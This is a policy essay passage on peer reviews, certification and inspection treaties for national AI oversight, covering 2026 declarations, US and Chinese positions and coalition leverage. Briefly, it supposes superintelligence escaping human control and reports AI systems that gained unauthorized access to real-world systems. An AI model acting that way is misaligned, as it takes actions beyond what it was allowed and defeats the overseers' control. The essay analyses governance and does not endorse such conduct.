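Voluntary reviews could start soon, while binding ones would take longer. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections of its frontier developers in the next year or two. Both might accept something more modest, since they already let international bodies review their banks and trade policies. If either stayed out, other countries could still produce useful reports but would have little power to make it join.

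### Voluntary reviews and reviews as a duty

Reviews could be voluntary, with governments inviting reviewers as they invite the IAEA's missions to nuclear regulators. This would be the quickest way to begin because states would not have to negotiate a treaty, and the first teams could test their questionnaire on governments that want the review to succeed. But most volunteers would have little to hide. Singapore might invite a team next year, but a government whose leading developer had just covered up an accident would not.

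Reviews could be mandatory for members, as they are at the IMF. Members would have to answer the reviewers' questions and host their visits, but they could ignore their advice. Powerful governments can accept this because they keep control of their own policies.

A duty to undergo reviews doesn't require a treaty. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board at its London summit in April 2009, and the board's members agree to undergo peer reviews as a condition of membership. The board published a review of the United States in 2013 and one of China in 2015.

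The main objection is that a government could go through a review every year and change nothing. Membership would have to bring some benefit, such as early warnings or help with testing models.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus on AI's risks, one to set standards, one to spread access to the technology, and one to do safety research. Country reviews would fit best in the standard-setting body, which would also help governments apply the standards and might monitor whether they do. Ho and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to make the standards hard to write.

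The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on AI and human rights, already contains a light version of this duty. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which includes all the member governments.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states, and was still short of that number in mid-2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and a signature alone does not oblige a country to report.

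Even if the convention were in force, reviewers would learn little from it about frontier models. Governments don't have to apply it to national security, and it largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so the reports usually wouldn't cover unreleased models.

### Certification backed by trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies or models, based on whether their rules and oversight met agreed standards. Members would pass laws banning imports that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop selling those jurisdictions advanced chips and other inputs.

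Suppose Canada and Japan had certificates and a third country did not. A developer in the third country could not sell its AI services in Canada or Japan, so it would have a reason to ask its government for better oversight. The organization could stay small because national regulators would supervise the developers, and national customs officers would enforce the bans. The FATF's grey list suggests that governments pass laws when they fear losing business.

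This arrangement would work best against countries that need the members more than the members need them. If the United States declined to seek a certificate, Canadian and Japanese companies would have to give up the American AI services that many of them rely on, so their governments would probably grant an exception. The ban on goods would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

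### Limits with inspectors

In the strictest proposals, states would agree on limits to AI development and let inspectors check that they comply. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such an agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers use the results.

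Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily and choose which facilities to offer. If states copied these terms for AI, inspectors would have the fewest rights in the countries with the most advanced models.

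The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published the most detailed treaty text in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a site that inspectors can monitor.

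The draft sets the cluster limit so low so that a group hiding a cluster below it could do little with that cluster alone. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer gets 40 percent of that speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. However, someone could hide many such clusters and try to link them.

The case for such a treaty is strong if its supporters are right about the danger. If superintelligence could escape human control and kill people everywhere, a government that ignores good advice puts every other country at risk, and reviews without binding limits on AI development would mostly record the danger rather than prevent it. But the United States and China would have to give up what they are racing to build. Developers passed the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations years ago, so they would have to stop making models like their current ones.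 Each government would also worry that the other was cheating, because a single secret project could bring an enormous advantage.

People who expect AI to be dangerous mainly through misuse and ordinary accidents can reasonably favor requiring countries to undergo reviews, an approach that leaves time to learn from mistakes. Those who expect a single uncontrollable system within a few years will find that far too slow. The disagreement is mostly about the technology, so better-designed reviews won't resolve it.

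### What governments signed in 2026

Twenty-two leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21, 2026. It comes closer to endorsing such a body than earlier statements did. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy models, with enough access for independent evaluators, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

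The signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries in Europe and beyond, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, though others can still sign it. The signatories promised only to explore an institution and did not mention regular reviews of countries.

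Two days later, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The council can impose binding duties on states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it could not force either country to undergo a review.

France gathered a partly different group on November 9. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

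Some of the promises would greatly help reviewers. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also want a common way to classify incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which many laws do not cover.

Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and adds that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US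 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The critics are right that nobody can enforce the declaration. But outsiders can check one part of it without a new institution, by counting a year from now how many signatories have published comparable test results.

Together, the two texts have signatories from 24 countries, five of which signed both. These countries would be the natural founders of a review.

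### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would rest on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
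- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The British AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Foreign Office said in an answer published by the UK Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that it would set out its full priorities after the summit.

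The G20 is a promising place to start because both the United States and China belong to it and it has already created a body that conducts peer reviews. But its leaders normally decide by consensus, so either country can block an agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both.

The guardrails announced so far concern developers. Britain could add a short commitment that each G20 government will undergo a review of how it oversees those developers. The London summit of 2009 is an encouraging precedent, but governments were far more willing to accept scrutiny then because they had just been through a financial collapse.

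### The American position

The Trump administration opposes international rules for AI but is willing to talk about specific dangers. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

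The administration has also avoided binding rules at home. Trump's June order on frontier models expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order also doesn't explain what officials should use their early access to models for, beyond deciding which ones it covers. The September order and the industry accord that accompanied it also favored working with companies. Because the government has not required its own developers to report, it would have trouble promising their data to an international team.

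Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. This explains its opposition to limits well, but it is less convincing for reviews, which would also tell the United States about other countries. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials made a similar argument for talks with China, which they said would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

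The United States has refused its latest UN human rights review but still takes part in IMF consultations and FATF evaluations. It is therefore more likely to accept a technical review run by people it considers competent than one run by a UN political body.

### The Chinese position

China supports international AI governance in principle and wants to shape it. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present the organization as a way to deepen international cooperation on innovation. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes it as a rival governance body and notes that China is also betting on open-source models.

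Chinese leaders have also spoken about the dangers of AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi repeated the call in Shenzhen.

China may still refuse to open its laboratories. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that Beijing can't accept checks that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

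China also has a particular reason to refuse a count of its chips. Smugglers brought in many of them, and an honest declaration of every chip and its location would help American investigators find the sellers. China would want a promise that nobody would use the data to enforce export controls, and the United States would find that promise hard to make.

The United States therefore has more to lose by revealing its unreleased models, and China by revealing its hardware. Chinese officials would see a review that began with chips as help for American export controls, while American officials would see one that began with the most capable models as help for Chinese developers. It would be fairer to begin with incident reports and testing methods.

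### What the two have agreed with each other

In September the United States and China created a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes otherwise very similar statements from both governments. The next exchange was due in November.

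The United States and China also plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

A warning channel is useful, but it does much less than a review. The government with the problem decides whether to send a warning, and neither side visits the other or asks regular questions. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

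The wider relationship between the United States and China remains difficult. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and rented computing power three days before Trump and Xi met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the détente.

### Why each might wait for the other

An example with invented numbers shows why the rules on access to reports matter. Suppose a country loses 3 points by being reviewed, because some of its secrets get out, and gains 5 by reading the other country's review. If both take part, each has a net gain of 2.

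If the body publishes everything, a country that stays out while the other takes part gains 5 points and loses none. Each would do better by staying out whatever the other did, so neither would join. If only participants can read the detailed reports, a country that stays out gains nothing, so it does better by joining as long as the other joins too. Each might still fear joining first and losing 3 points for nothing. They could remove that fear by agreeing that neither review starts until both have signed.

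This is an argument for letting only participating states read the confidential annex. But the numbers could easily be less favorable. If a review revealed how far ahead a developer was, one country's gain might be the other's loss, leaving them nothing to bargain over. Reports on near misses are different, because both countries are safer if neither repeats the other's mistake.

### What a coalition could learn on its own

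Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to stay out. The table shows how much of that computing power reviewers could examine with the host government's consent if every country except these two joined. The figures cover the 500 largest AI supercomputers and come from the UN scientific panel, as cited by Tanner and colleagues.

| Who takes part | Share of computing power on members' territory |
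|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States and China | 10 percent |
| Everyone except the United States | 25 percent |
| Everyone except China | 85 percent |
| Everyone | 100 percent |

Reviewers could still write about a country that refused to take part, using outside estimates of its chips and tests of its released models. Britain could add what it learns from Google DeepMind in London, and the European Commission could add what it learns under the AI Act.

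A chapter on an absent country would give governments shared facts about it but much weaker early warnings. Without the United States, reviewers would have no official access to what most frontier developers use internally, and they would hear about many accidents only if a company or an employee chose to speak. If either the United States or China stayed out, the review also couldn't reassure the other.

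Members would learn about gaps in their own oversight. A government could find out that its regulator can't test a frontier model, or that nobody knows who rents the chips in its largest data center. These findings would be worth the modest cost of the reviews, but they would not make the leading developers any safer.

### What pressure it could apply

Some likely members control the supply of equipment needed to make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and German companies supply other essential equipment and parts. In theory, these countries could block exports to any country that declined a review.

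They have already used most of this leverage against China. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines. The United States also restricts sales of the best chips, and Bessent says China has ordered few of the second-tier chips it is allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own.

Using the same leverage against the United States would be even harder. A Taiwanese company makes most of the chips that American developers use, so the coalition would need Taiwan to act against the country it relies on for protection. ASML also depends on American parts. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories to secure supplies of chips and minerals. These three are unlikely to withhold those supplies from the United States a few months later.

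Countries that host foreign data centers could require the operators to report very large customers and training runs. This would be cheaper and easier to defend, because a government would regulate only data centers on its own territory. But developers could move their most sensitive work home, and the United States could refuse to license chip exports to a country whose rules it disliked.

Access to customers is the coalition's most useful leverage. Europe, Japan, Canada and Britain together form a large enough market that few developers would leave it to avoid answering a questionnaire. The members could ask every developer, foreign or domestic, for the same test results and incident reports. This would get them the cooperation of the companies, but not of the companies' governments.

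### Do small groups grow?

Several international agreements began with a small group and later covered most of the world, but the United States usually belonged from the start.

| Agreement | First members | Membership later | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention (copyright) | 10 signatories in 1886 | More than 180 | Joined in 1989 | Joined in 1992 |
| World trade rules (GATT, then WTO) | 23 in 1947 | 166 | Founder | Joined the WTO in 2001 |
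| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 24 countries and the European Community in 1987 | Every UN member | Founder | Joined in 1991 |
| FATF (money laundering) | 16 in 1989 | About 40, with over 200 places committed to its standards | Founder | Joined in 2007 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 122 signatories in 1997 | More than 160 | Never joined | Never joined |
| Budapest Convention (cybercrime) | 30 signatories in 2001 | About 80 | Signed in 2001, ratified in 2006 | Never joined |

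These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and many small groups that never grew are now forgotten. Still, they follow a fairly clear pattern, in which outsiders joined when members controlled something the outsiders wanted. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, and later paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. China negotiated for 15 years to enter the world trade system because it wanted secure access to foreign markets.

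The Mine Ban Treaty shows the limits of starting with a coalition of middle-sized countries. Most of the world joined, but the largest military powers stayed out because they did not want to give up a weapon they considered useful. The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for more than a century, and joined once its film and software companies wanted better protection abroad. A coalition on AI might also have to wait a long time for the United States to join, and AI developers are unlikely to slow down in the meantime.

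A group that included the United States but not China would have better prospects than one with neither. It would cover most frontier developers from the start and control much of what the rest of the world wants to buy. But China might respond by building up its own organization. Chan and Alden, of a foreign policy institute at the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. They also warn of hollow new institutions, a problem more likely in a coalition without either country.

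The founders could reduce the risk of a split by letting Chinese laboratories help design the tests and letting any country join on the same terms. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, so Beijing may have some interest.

A small group might be most useful after a serious accident. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules usually follow disasters, and that countries respond better when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in evidently wasn't serious enough to prompt such rules. In their September statement, the 22 leaders cited AI systems that had recently gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, but asked only to explore a new institution. If something worse happens, governments could extend an existing review, with its questionnaire,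 trained staff and a few years of reports, much faster than they could design a new one.
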